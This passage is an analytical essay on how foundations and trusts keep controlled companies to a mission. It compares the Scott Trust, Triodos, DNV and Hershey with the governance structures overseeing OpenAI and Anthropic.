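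American law therefore distinguishes charities mainly by where their donations come from. This guards against a rich founder who uses a foundation to keep control of a business, but not against an investor on whom the business depends. The federal tax agency has little practical ability to check whether a subsidiary serves its parent's mission. State attorneys general seldom have the resources to intervene, despite the two settlements at Hershey. Denmark's authority has stronger powers, but even it would struggle to enforce a charter that required a company to behave responsibly, because it would have to distinguish breaches of the charter from business judgements.

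## Can a foundation hold the company itself to a mission when outside investors want profit?

A socially oriented firm is one whose own conduct should serve the mission. A foundation that controls such a firm must constantly judge things the accounts don't show, such as whether a newspaper went easy on an advertiser or a safety inspector passed an unsound ship. The foundation may also share ownership with investors who would earn more if the company abandoned the mission.

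### Why a mission is harder to oversee than profit

A board can judge a company's profitability by looking at competitors' returns and often at the share price. There is no market measure of how well the company serves its mission, so a board that suspects managers are neglecting the mission often has little evidence beyond what they report.

Eldar and Ørberg separate missions that help identifiable people from those that provide public goods, such as ethical journalism or the responsible development of AI. If a lender that is supposed to serve poor borrowers starts choosing richer ones, an auditor can check who received the loans, but public goods have no list of recipients.

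The more a mission costs, the more tempting it is to drop. Suppose a fair-trade coffee company earns an extra €500,000 a year because customers pay more for its coffee, and it uses €400,000 of this to pay poor farmers higher prices. If it quietly went back to paying farmers ordinary prices, its profit would rise by €400,000 a year until customers noticed. Eldar and Ørberg regard this kind of drift as taking money that customers, or donors making tax-deductible gifts, had provided for the mission.

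A nonprofit can't sell shares in itself, because it isn't allowed to pay out its surplus. If its work needs more capital than donors will give, it has to set up a company and sell shares in that company. Most buyers will see the mission as an expense. They may have paid less for their shares because of it, and dropping the mission would then give them a gain they never paid for.

### Gifts and dependence

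Eldar and Ørberg identify two ways investors can gain influence: gifts to the nonprofit and the company's dependence on capital. An investor with 40 percent of the coffee company would gain €160,000 a year if the company stopped paying farmers extra. Giving the nonprofit €50,000 a year would therefore be profitable if it persuaded the board not to examine the company too closely. A donor without shares would gain nothing financially from the same gift.

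The US Treasury described a version of this in its 1965 report on foundations. A donor who held shares in the company could discourage the foundation from selling its shares, because a sale might lower the price of his. He could also combine the foundation's votes with his own to control the business.

An investor can influence a company that depends on its money without offering anything in return. It can threaten to withhold the next investment, or to start a rival business and hire the company's staff. Eldar and Ørberg believe Microsoft had this kind of power over OpenAI in 2023, although the nonprofit's board was formally independent of Microsoft.

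Even a board that cares only about the mission can give way to this pressure. Suppose that refusing an investor's demand carries a 30 percent chance that the company collapses and the mission ends, while accepting it would weaken the mission by 20 percent. The board should accept, because it keeps 80 percent of the mission for certain instead of an expected 70 percent. But if it accepts three such demands, only 51 percent of the original mission is left (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The directors need another source of money. A rule about their independence would not help, because nobody has bribed or befriended them.

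### When is a founder or donor the greater danger?

Eldar and Ørberg argue that American limits on large donors and Danish rules on founders restrict the wrong people. They found no country that explicitly requires a nonprofit's board to be independent of outside investors in its company. In an article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago website, they see "little justification" for limiting founders and donors who have no financial stake.

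Their argument is persuasive for socially oriented firms. A founder who gave away a fortune for a purpose may be the most willing to defend it. Patagonia's founder, for example, put the company's voting shares in a trust to protect its purpose. But a founder's personal influence ends at death, and a company may need outside capital for as long as it grows.

But a founder or donor can sometimes be a greater danger than outside investors. If the company has no outside investors, the founder may be the only person with enough power to pull it away from its mission. Eldar and Ørberg concede that an entrepreneur could use tax-deductible donations to build a business that competes unfairly, even without investors. A founder can also reinterpret the mission, which is less clearly defined than profit. If the founder of an ethical bank decides that a profitable new line of lending is ethical after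 all, few directors will feel entitled to disagree.

Testing for a financial stake also misses some conflicts. A donor who owns a competitor has no stake in the nonprofit's company, but would profit if the nonprofit held it back. And a nonprofit that relies on one donor's yearly gifts is open to the same threat as a company that relies on one investor.

The evidence on either side is slight. Eldar and Ørberg rely mainly on OpenAI for their case against investors, and they describe the evidence behind the American restrictions on donors as largely anecdotal. They cite Bosch as proof that a founder's influence need not harm a mission, but Robert Bosch died in 1942. The company's later history shows how people followed his wishes after his death, so it isn't evidence of how a board copes with a living founder. A better rule would cover anyone who stands to gain from the nonprofit's decisions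 or whose money it can't do without, whether investor, founder or donor.

### What could keep investors in check?

Eldar and Ørberg want nonprofits to disclose who else owns shares in their companies, so that regulators know where mission drift is most likely. They would also bar people with a financial stake in the company from influencing the nonprofit's board. Disclosure would put little burden on nonprofits. The independence rule would need to cover gifts as well as board seats, or an investor without a seat could still influence the board by donating to the nonprofit.

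One proposal is to certify companies that serve disadvantaged people, as the US government already does for lenders that serve communities with little access to credit. For companies that provide public goods, where certification is less practical, the same proposal would have the nonprofit explain in regular filings how its company pursues the mission. A public authority would review the filings and investigate if necessary. It could remove a board that persistently refused to use its votes for the mission, and the board could challenge the decision in court.

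Their model is the Charity Commission, which supervises charities in England and Wales. It found that one charity, Fashion for Relief, had spent heavily on luxury travel and little on charitable work. At another, the Cowesby Trust, it found that none of the spending had served the charity's stated purpose, and a former trustee received a ten-year ban. Both cases concerned misspent money, which accounts can reveal. They don't show that the Commission could tell whether a certifier's safety standards had slipped or a newspaper had become timid.

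None of these measures would give a company money, so they do little to reduce its dependence on investors. Some companies instead limit what investors can gain or decide. Better Society Capital, a British firm that finances charities and social enterprises, caps commercial investors at 5 percent of the votes and pays out at most half of its accumulated profits after tax. Under the same payout limit, the coffee company could pay out only €200,000 of its extra €400,000, and the investor with 40 percent would receive €80,000. But investors with less to gain will also provide less capital.

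The British fair-trade company Cafédirect relies on a golden share, which lets a nonprofit veto fundamental changes. The veto would stop shareholders from formally abolishing the mission, but it probably wouldn't stop managers from gradually buying more coffee from large, well-run farms.

The table compares six companies with a social mission. The first three columns come mostly from Eldar and Ørberg, and the last is inferred from who pays and who profits.

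| Company | Who controls the votes | Who has the economic interest | Who might gain from a weaker mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | Scott Trust | Scott Trust | Managers under pressure to cut losses |
| Triodos Bank | A foundation, SAAT | Outside investors | Investors who want higher returns |
| Cafédirect | Shareholders, subject to a nonprofit's veto | Shareholders | Shareholders |
| Better Society Capital | Oversight Trust, with 80% | Shareholders, with limited payouts | Commercial banks that hold shares |
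| DNV | Its foundation | Its foundation | Clients who want an easy certificate |
| Lloyd's Register | Its foundation | Its foundation | Clients who want an easy certificate |

### The Guardian's endowment

The Guardian, a British newspaper, needs no outside shareholders because its owner, the Scott Trust, is rich. The trust is legally a limited company, but its articles give it a purpose instead of private beneficiaries. According to its governance framework (Scott Trust, 2025), it must above all secure the Guardian's finances and editorial independence "in perpetuity". It must also promote press freedom and liberal journalism elsewhere, but only as far as this is consistent with its main purpose.

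The Scott Trust funds its operating business, whereas at most foundation-owned firms the company pays the foundation. The trust's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025) puts its endowment at £1,246.3 million in March 2025. In the year to that month, the operating business used £24.3 million more cash than it took in, down from £36.5 million the year before. This shortfall was about 2 percent of the endowment, which could have covered the same amount every year for 51 years without earning anything.

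Readers provide nearly two-thirds of the Guardian's revenue, and 1.3 million of them support it regularly online. No single reader pays enough to threaten the paper by leaving, and readers own no shares, so they are close to the donors Eldar and Ørberg consider harmless. But as a group, readers may prefer journalism that confirms their opinions, and ownership rules don't protect an editor from that pressure.

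The Trust chooses the editor-in-chief, sets her salary and can dismiss her, but leaves editorial decisions to her. A separate board runs the business. The Trust can therefore protect the mission without measuring it, by picking an editor who believes in independent journalism and keeping commercial managers from overruling her.

The weakness is that the editor sits on the Trust's board. She helps choose its chair, who would probably have to lead any attempt to remove her. In 2024–25 she earned £602,000 as editor, while most of the other directors received £14,000. The Trust has guarded better than the Novo Nordisk Foundation did against a retiring leader becoming its chair. A retiring editor may do so only in extraordinary circumstances and with the unanimous consent of the directors who have no conflict of interest. Ordinary directors normally leave after ten years, though members of the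 Scott family can stay for 20.

### Was the sale of the Observer a betrayal?

The Observer, a Sunday newspaper founded in 1791, joined the Guardian's group in 1993. In December 2024 the Trust agreed to sell it to Tortoise Media, a digital start-up. Journalists at both papers went on strike for 48 hours. Hours after the strike ended, the Trust's chair, Ole Jacob Sunde, told staff that the sale met the Trust's criteria (Phillips, 2024, *Staff react with fury to the Observer sale*).

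Tortoise paid for the Observer in cash and shares. Sharecast's *Guardian signs deal to sell Observer newspaper to Tortoise Media* (2024) reported that Tortoise had pledged £25 million of investment, including £5 million from the Trust. The Trust received a 9 percent stake in Tortoise. LBC's *Sale of Observer newspaper to Tortoise Media agreed* (2024) reported that the Trust also got seats on Tortoise's editorial and commercial boards and a commitment to keep printing the paper on Sundays.

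The Guardian's group had no outside investors who could have forced it to sell the Observer. Its board said the deal would give the newspaper "access to much-needed investment" (Jones, 2024, *Sale of Observer newspaper to Tortoise Media agreed*). But the £20 million that came from sources other than the Trust equalled only 1.6 percent of the Trust's endowment. The Trust could have paid for the investment itself but preferred to concentrate on the Guardian.

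The sale of the Observer was faithful to the Trust's main purpose. The articles protect the Guardian by name but give the Observer no similar protection. In a letter to staff three months before the sale, the chair of the Scott Trust (2024) defined his responsibility as the Guardian's financial health and independence. The directors need a 75 percent majority to sell a significant part of the Guardian or end a significant business activity. That rule would have applied to the Observer only if the paper counted as such an activity.

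It is less clear whether the sale served the wider purpose of promoting liberal journalism. Tortoise promised to protect the Observer's editorial independence and to honour the Trust's liberal values in its editorial code. As sole owner, the Trust could have enforced those standards, but with 9 percent it can only object from its seats on the boards. The Trust also wrote the criteria for the sale and decided that the deal met them. The strike doesn't prove that the Trust betrayed its purpose, because the journalists had their own jobs to protect.

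The Guardian has since planned to add about 55 posts in Britain, the United States and Australia over a year (Tobitt, 2026, *Guardian to create 55 jobs in digital and global push*). This fits the Trust's priorities, though growing income from readers could explain it without the sale. The case shows how much depends on the wording of a mission, since a founder who wanted permanent protection for both papers would have had to name both.

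### Triodos Bank: investors without votes

Triodos, a Dutch bank, lends to environmental, social and cultural projects. Unlike the Guardian, it has many outside investors. A foundation called SAAT holds all the voting shares and issues depositary receipts, which give investors the economic value of the shares. Eldar and Ørberg write that SAAT's task is to keep outside shareholders from influencing the bank's social and environmental aims.

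The Dutch retailer Ahold used a similar arrangement, in which the foundation decided in advance to support every proposal from management. The legal form keeps investors from taking over, but it doesn't determine whether the foundation serves the mission or the managers.

The sharpest conflict at Triodos was over investors' ability to get their money back. The bank used to set the price of the receipts from the book value of its assets. When too many holders wanted to sell, it suspended trading in 2020 and again in January 2021. Trading resumed in 2023 on a platform where buyers and sellers set the price, which was far lower. The receipts moved to the Amsterdam stock exchange in 2025. Investors could sell again, but SAAT still held the votes.

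This concession on trading was not in itself a retreat from ethical lending, but it may create a new pressure. A bank needs capital to support its loans, and if the price of its receipts halves, it must issue twice as many to raise the same amount. Managers who want to expand therefore have a reason to please investors who can't vote.

Triodos's loans would be better evidence of whether it kept to its mission than its voting structure. If the bank had drifted, the share of its lending that went to its chosen causes would have fallen, or it would have widened its definition of those causes to include more profitable borrowers. It would be especially useful to know which profitable loans the bank refused and whether SAAT ever opposed the managers over lending.

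### Safety certifiers without outside shareholders

DNV, the Norwegian safety certifier, and its British competitor Lloyd's Register each belong entirely to a foundation with a safety mission, so no outside shareholder can press them to lower their standards.

Customers of foundation-owned certifiers may still want them to be lenient. A shipowner who pays for an inspection usually wants the ship to pass, and can take its business to another certifier. The foundations also need their companies to make money, because the profits pay for research and education in safety. Eldar and Ørberg list Lloyd's Register as both an income-generating and a socially oriented firm. A foundation that refuses to lower its standards might lose clients and then have less to spend on its charitable work.

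Concern for their reputation, however, gives certifiers a reason to be strict, since insurers and port authorities have little use for a certificate from a careless inspector. An investor-owned certifier would have the same reason, so the survival of DNV and Lloyd's Register is weak evidence for the benefits of foundation ownership. Comparing them with Bureau Veritas, a French certifier whose shares trade in Paris, would be more useful. Port inspectors sometimes detain unsafe ships, so researchers could compare how often each company's certified ships are detained, after allowing for the ships' age and type.

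### Many figures on profit, few on missions

The research on profit compares hundreds of companies over many years, but the evidence on missions in this section comes from a few companies, and much of it is the owners' own accounts of what they did. This evidence can show that an arrangement is possible, but not how often it works.

Schröder and Thomsen found higher environmental and social ratings at foundation-owned firms, and these ratings cover more companies. But Eldar and Ørberg object that the ratings are inconsistent and may not capture real social benefits. They add that employees on the website Glassdoor rated Ikea 3.8 and Carlsberg 3.7, against 3.6 for the American retailer Target and 4.3 for the brewer Heineken, and that all four companies have similar climate targets. Four companies are too few to settle the matter. Ikea and Carlsberg also exist mainly to earn money for their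 foundations, so even a large sample of such firms would be weak evidence of whether a foundation can enforce a mission.

Newspapers would suit a better study because anyone can read what they produce. Researchers could follow newspapers that moved between foundation and investor ownership, and compare them with similar ones that kept the same owner. They could count reporters and original investigations, and check whether coverage of large advertisers became less critical. Data on profits would help them separate the owner's influence from the industry's general decline.

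The Observer offers one such comparison, since it left the Scott Trust's full ownership in April 2025 while the Guardian stayed. But the sale changed more than the owner. Press Gazette reported that Observer journalists who didn't want to move to Tortoise could apply for voluntary redundancy. It also reported that Tortoise planned a daily digital edition with new teams of reporters. A study would need many newspapers to separate the effect of the new owner from the effects of new staff and new money.

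## How do the overseers of OpenAI and Anthropic compare with older controlling foundations?

The Scott Trust can protect the Guardian partly because it is rich enough to do without investors. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both say they exist to make advanced AI good for humanity, need far more outside capital than a newspaper or a brewery. Each has an overseer that is supposed to put the mission first, but the two have little in common. OpenAI's overseer held about a quarter of the company's equity when the company took its present form, and most of the overseer's directors also sit on the company's board. Anthropic's overseer has no claim on the company's profits, and none of its members sits on the company's board.

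### OpenAI: control through special shares

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025 it turned that business into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. The directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. The Foundation then held 26 percent of the equity, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

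The Foundation controls OpenAI through its Class N shares, which carry the sole right to appoint the company's directors. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could therefore sell its entire 26 percent equity stake and still choose the board. OpenAI's Class N shares separate control from capital completely, whereas Novo Nordisk's A shares give their owner a share of the votes about three times its share of the capital.

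OpenAI accepted a list of conditions in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), who supervises charities in the state. The most important are:

- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or, with some exceptions, create new shares that vote on directors.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
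- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.
- The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California.

Delaware, where both bodies are incorporated, also obtained a promise of advance notice of significant governance changes, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

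On paper, the power to halt a release goes further than anything in the older cases. But the memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the Class N shares, and the duty to give notice does not give the recipient a veto. The memorandum also gives the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors but does not use that word for the power to remove them. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, written by a coalition that monitors the restructuring, calls the right of removal non-exclusive. Other shareholders may therefore be able to dismiss a director, though only the Foundation could choose the replacement.

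The committee also steps in only by exception. Under OpenAI's safety framework, chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The committee's part-time directors can overrule that decision only if they learn of a problem early enough.

### Nine people on both boards

In October 2025 every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, the chair of the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. The memorandum required a second Foundation-only director within a year, and OpenAI said one director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board. In July 2026 the bankers David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards, which Bret Taylor chairs (Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). In September the Foundation added Paul Christiano,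 an AI safety researcher, who attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

| After | Foundation directors | Also on the company's board | Board overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The restructuring, October 2025 | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| Vélez and Vince, July 2026 | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | 11 | 9 | 82% |

*OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the restructuring, accepts that Christiano's appointment met the memorandum's requirement about six weeks before the deadline. But the Foundation met it by enlarging its board. No existing director gave up a seat at the company, and the number of people serving on both boards rose from seven to nine.

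Hansmann and Thomsen's Danish foundations had an average board overlap of about 55 percent, and the most profitable companies had some overlap but no more than 25 percent. OpenAI's 82 percent is well above both figures. Only about three of the 110 Danish companies had an overlap above 75 percent but short of complete, too few to draw conclusions from. Overlap was complete in 39 percent of observations, so OpenAI would not have looked unusual in Denmark twenty years ago. Today it would have to explain its overlap, because the Danish code recommends that most of a foundation's directors stay off the company's board.

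Seven of the nine shared directors would have to leave one of the two boards to bring the overlap into the best Danish range. On a board of 11, two shared directors make an overlap of 18 percent, and three make 27 percent.

### OpenAI's score on the Foundation Governance Index

Hansmann and Thomsen's index gives a point for each structural feature that should make a foundation's board behave like a detached owner. OpenAI's shares do not yet trade publicly. Altman called September 2026 an "ill-advised moment" for a listing (Garfinkle (2026), *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*), and in November the company's president said it expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson (2026), *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). The table scores the Foundation now and after a listing, assuming nothing else changes.

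| Feature | Now | After listing | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board separation | 0 | 0 | Nine people sit on both boards, and the limit is two |
| Private outside owners | 1 | 0 | Others own about three-quarters of the equity, for now privately |
| Listed shares | 0 | 1 | The shares would trade on an exchange |
| Multiple companies | 0 | 0 | OpenAI Group is the only operating company the Foundation is known to control |
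| Physical separation | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | Both headquarters must be in California, but not necessarily at different addresses |
| Charitable purpose | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | The mission concerns one technology but is extremely broad |
| Total | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | |

Whether the OpenAI Foundation earns the charity point is a matter of interpretation. Hansmann and Thomsen gave no point to foundations that could support only one field. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, benefits everyone. Kurie considers this mission broad enough to justify almost any decision. The Foundation's funding priorities already include research on diseases.

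If OpenAI listed its shares, the Foundation's total would stay the same, because it would lose the point for private owners and gain the one for listed shares. The Danish evidence is flawed, but it links private owners to profit more clearly than any other feature, and it shows almost no link for listed shares.

The index predicts profit, not safety. Of its items, only separate boards and separate premises might help directors resist the company whatever the subject, and OpenAI scores 0 or 1 on those two.

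### The case for overlap, and the case against

OpenAI says its foundation and company share directors so that its mission and commercial success advance together and "to avoid fragmented governance". This argument has some merit. A director who sits at the company hears about a new model while the company can still change it, whereas a separate foundation might learn of it only after the decision. Danish companies that shared no directors with their foundations earned rather little, and a public split between owner and board can be damaging, as it was at Novo Nordisk in 2025.

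OpenAI's arrangements weaken the argument about information, though. Kolter has the right to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees and to receive whatever the directors receive. Christiano also attends as an observer. If two people can be well informed without a vote at the company, the other nine could be too. Unity is the better argument, but a captured foundation would also never disagree with its company, so agreement between the boards can't show whether OpenAI's foundation is captured.

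The main objection is that the directors oversee themselves. The Foundation's board is supposed to judge whether the company's board has been faithful to the mission, and nine of its eleven members would be judging their own work. If Kolter and Christiano concluded that the company's board had failed, they would need four of those nine for a majority. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still thinks the final settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have reduced the nonprofit to little more than a grant-maker. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* is more sceptical and describes the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman.

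The memorandum tries to address this problem by requiring directors who serve on both boards to take a yearly course on their duties to each, so that they remain loyal to the mission. The company's chief compliance officer teaches the course with outside lawyers, which means that a company employee helps teach the overseers how to be independent of the company.

Shared directors also make it harder to review deals that involve the directors themselves. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, which draws on documents from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, while Altman and a fellow director, Adam D'Angelo, owned shares in Cerebras. Taylor runs Sierra, a company that is an OpenAI partner. The terms may have been fair, and the page does not show who took part in the decisions. But a separate foundation board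 could have reviewed the terms independently, whereas most members of OpenAI's would be reviewing a deal made while they sat on the company's board. OpenAI counts both Taylor and D'Angelo as independent, and, as in Denmark, the board itself decides who qualifies.

### What a halted release would cost the Foundation

The Foundation's wealth creates a conflict that separate boards would not remove. Its holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Of this, $140.2 billion was equity in the company and $26.8 billion rights to further shares. Practically all of the Foundation's wealth therefore depends on one company, while Hershey's trustees thought 57 percent was too much.

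If the safety committee delayed a model and the company's value fell by 1 percent, the Foundation's stake would lose $1.4 billion, about 34 times the $41 million it gave away in 2025. That year is a low benchmark because the Foundation held its stake for only the last two months. A director could honestly think the money would do more good in medical research than the delay would do for safety. The mission covers both, so it doesn't settle which should come first. This conflict will grow as the Foundation's grants grow.

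The Foundation's rights to further shares add to the temptation. Under a warrant, it receives significant extra equity if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which requires growth of about 16.6 percent a year. OpenAI presents this as a way to tie the Foundation's resources to the company's long-term value, which would be sensible if the Foundation only needed income. But the Foundation must sometimes tell the company to slow down, and the warrant gives it a financial reason not to. It could reduce this conflict by gradually selling its shares, since it would keep the right to appoint the board, but it would then have less reason to care whether the company was well run.

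### November 2023: a formal power that the board could not use

OpenAI's nonprofit already had the formal power to choose the company's leaders in 2023, and its directors had no financial stake in the outcome. On 17 November they dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly the whole workforce threatened to resign, and Microsoft signalled that it would hire them, as Kurie recounts. Four days after the dismissal, Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. According to Stokel-Walker, an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, so the directors may simply have made a bad decision. But the episode shows that the right to dismiss a chief executive gives a board little power when the staff can leave together and the main investor is willing to employ them. The Novo Nordisk Foundation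 could replace its company's leaders in 2025 partly because the drugs, patents and factories would have stayed with the company whoever left. Neither Class N shares nor more distance between the boards would have given OpenAI's directors that security.

### Anthropic: a trust without a stake, and founders with votes

Anthropic, whose shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026, is also a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form permits directors to balance profit against the public interest but makes them accountable only to shareholders. The trust is meant to fill that gap. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) presents the trust as Anthropic's main innovation.

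Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the listing, describes several classes of shares. The trust holds Class T, which elects and removes a majority of the directors but has no other general vote and no claim on profits. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single Class F share, which also has no claim on profits but carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Public investors hold ordinary Class A shares. Strategic business partners mostly hold shares without votes, which Anthropic confusingly also calls Class N.

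The trust's directors hold four of the board's seven seats, but the trust has less control over one of those four, which makes its majority less secure. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of a TechCrunch report, the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice for that seat and leave the decision to the employees. It can do the same if the trust removes that director without alleging misconduct.

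| Seats | Who fills them | Who can object |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The trust | Nobody, as far as the published accounts show |
| One "designated" seat | The trust | The nominating committee, which can call an employee vote |
| Three | Shareholders, with 50.1% of the votes held by the founders | Other shareholders, but only if most of the founders cannot agree |

So the trust can count on three seats and the founders on three, and the designated director may decide between them. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of the founders, sits on the nominating committee, which can challenge the trust. Her seat is allowed because Nasdaq exempts companies controlled by a single holder from its usual rule that such committees be independent, and Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report).

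The employee vote can reasonably be defended. In 2023 OpenAI's staff overruled their board without having a vote, by threatening to resign, and a ballot at least gives such a revolt an orderly form and limits it to one seat. It would also offer some protection against a trust that had been captured. But employees whose pay includes shares have their own interest in growth, and managers can influence them more easily than they can influence outsiders.

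The trust's right to choose a majority of the board protects the mission only while the trust uses it. In October 2026 one of the four board seats the trust fills was vacant, so its appointees made up only half of the sitting board. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the company's certificate before the listing allowed the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to break a tie. The trust could give its appointees a majority at any time by filling the vacant seat.

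The trustees choose their own successors, like the directors of most Danish foundations, but serve one-year terms. The trust has places for five and had four members in October: Neil Shah, the chair, who works in global health; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist and the newest member (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence, and he called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

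None of Anthropic's four trustees sits on its board, so the overlap is zero. This puts OpenAI and Anthropic on opposite sides of the range of overlap in which Danish companies did best. Anthropic's trustees won't have to judge their own decisions, but they depend on managers and the directors they have appointed for information about the company. Frazier also found no explicit rule in the prospectus that leaves a decision on releasing a dangerous model to the board.

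| Overseer | Its share of the equity | Its power over the company's board | People on both boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% in October 2025 | Appoints every director | 9 of 11 |
| Anthropic's trust | None | Elects 4 of 7 directors | 0 of 4 |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | About 28% | 77% of shareholder votes | 1 of 10 |
| Hershey Trust | About 28% | About 80% of shareholder votes | At most 3 |
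| Bosch's Industrietreuhand | Almost none | Up to 93% of shareholder votes | At least 1 |

Bosch's Industrietreuhand is the older body most like Anthropic's trust, because it too votes without sharing in the profits. Such trustees lose nothing if the company gives up revenue for safety, whereas the OpenAI Foundation would lose billions. They also gain nothing from good management, so only their sense of duty makes them diligent. But the Industrietreuhand casts nearly all the votes on every question, while Anthropic's trust generally votes only on its own directors. The founders can outvote everyone else on other shareholder proposals. According to Reuters, the filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

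Anthropic has planned for the end of its founders' power. Once most of the founders have gone and the Class F share has lapsed, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it slow for shareholders to replace the board. The company has also considered what happens if someone else acquires the trust's shares. It says it wants to keep "long-term flexibility", which founders in Denmark lack because they give up their shares irrevocably.

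Investors' money remains the more likely source of pressure. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales after costs. With that much money, Anthropic has less to fear for a while from any single investor's threat to withhold funds. But some of the buyers were also suppliers. Broadcom, which provides computing equipment and offers loans to help pay for it, bought about $1 billion of shares. Google bought about $10 billion, and Anthropic can still ask it for another $10 billion in financing under certain conditions. Nonvoting shares keep such partners out of board elections, but a supplier can still delay equipment and a lender can still set conditions.

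### Is Hershey the right precedent?

Kurie, an anthropologist who grew up in Hershey and wrote a book about its trust, argues that OpenAI now faces the same test as the trust. In both cases, a charity controls a large company, its leaders could give up that control, and their legitimacy depends on people outside the boardroom who feel they have a claim. Kurie thinks the directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards concentrate more power than Hershey's ever did. The settlements with Pennsylvania's attorney general support his view, since they allow at most three Hershey trustees on the chocolate company's board.

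Kurie's remedy is relentless outside scrutiny. He hopes it will come from California's elected attorney general and from EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than sixty foundations, unions and nonprofits that monitors the OpenAI Foundation. The Hershey case is less reassuring than he suggests, because Pennsylvania's attorney general put the town's jobs ahead of the school in 2002.

California's attorney general could face a similar temptation. The memorandum's opening paragraphs mention the thousands of jobs that OpenAI provides and a benefit to the state's economy of more than a billion dollars a year. Its first commitment is to keep both headquarters in California. Kurie reports that OpenAI had hinted at leaving if oversight became too heavy-handed. The attorney general must hold the foundation to a mission for all of humanity but answers to the voters of one state, and many of them would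 notice the loss of a large employer sooner than a lapse in safety. This does not prove that the state accepted weaker safety terms in return for jobs.

The legal checks also differ. If Pennsylvania's attorney general objects to a sale of Hershey, the trustees must prove that the sale is necessary. The California memorandum requires notice and information, but the attorney general would have to rely on general charity law to stop the Foundation. However, California's office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, and it meets members of the Foundation's board twice a year and senior company staff every quarter. These meetings make the office less likely to first learn of a sale from a newspaper, as the people of Hershey did.

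The comparison is weakest on the mission, because the Hershey school needs only money from its company, while the OpenAI Foundation must also judge whether its company has tested an AI model thoroughly enough.

### How far does the older record transfer?

Some of the older foundations' problems can arise in any industry. Directors depend on managers for information, and formal tests of independence can miss old loyalties. At OpenAI, one person normally chairs the boards of both the foundation and the company, an arrangement that the Novo Nordisk Foundation calls a temporary exception.

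The failures of older foundations are probably better evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic than their successes are. A foundation in any industry could hold investors' votes and give them to management, as Ahold's did. But a century of profitable brewing is weak evidence of whether a foundation would withdraw a profitable product because it was dangerous.

Several differences are reasons not to apply the older foundations' record to OpenAI and Anthropic at all. The founders of most older foundations are dead, so directors who see themselves as a founder's heirs serve wishes that can no longer change. Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the company and sits on both boards, and two of Anthropic's founders sit on its board. Directors loyal to a living founder may find it hard to distinguish the mission from what the founder currently wants. Eldar and Ørberg would reply that a living founder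 may also be the mission's best defender.

The need for capital is just as important. Danish foundation-owned firms finance themselves cautiously, which keeps them independent of lenders and investors, and their good record may depend on this. An AI developer that relied on its own profits would soon fall behind its competitors. If independence comes from not needing outside money, then OpenAI and Anthropic lack the condition that made the foundation work, even though they have copied its legal form.

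Their missions may also require them to give up profit, sometimes a great deal at short notice. The statistical studies measured returns, survival and changes of management, but none recorded a foundation stopping its company from selling something lucrative. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's refusal of the Serono merger in 2004 comes closest, but it protected the company's base in Denmark, not the public. A board that is very good at replacing an underperforming chief executive may have no experience of telling a successful one to stop.

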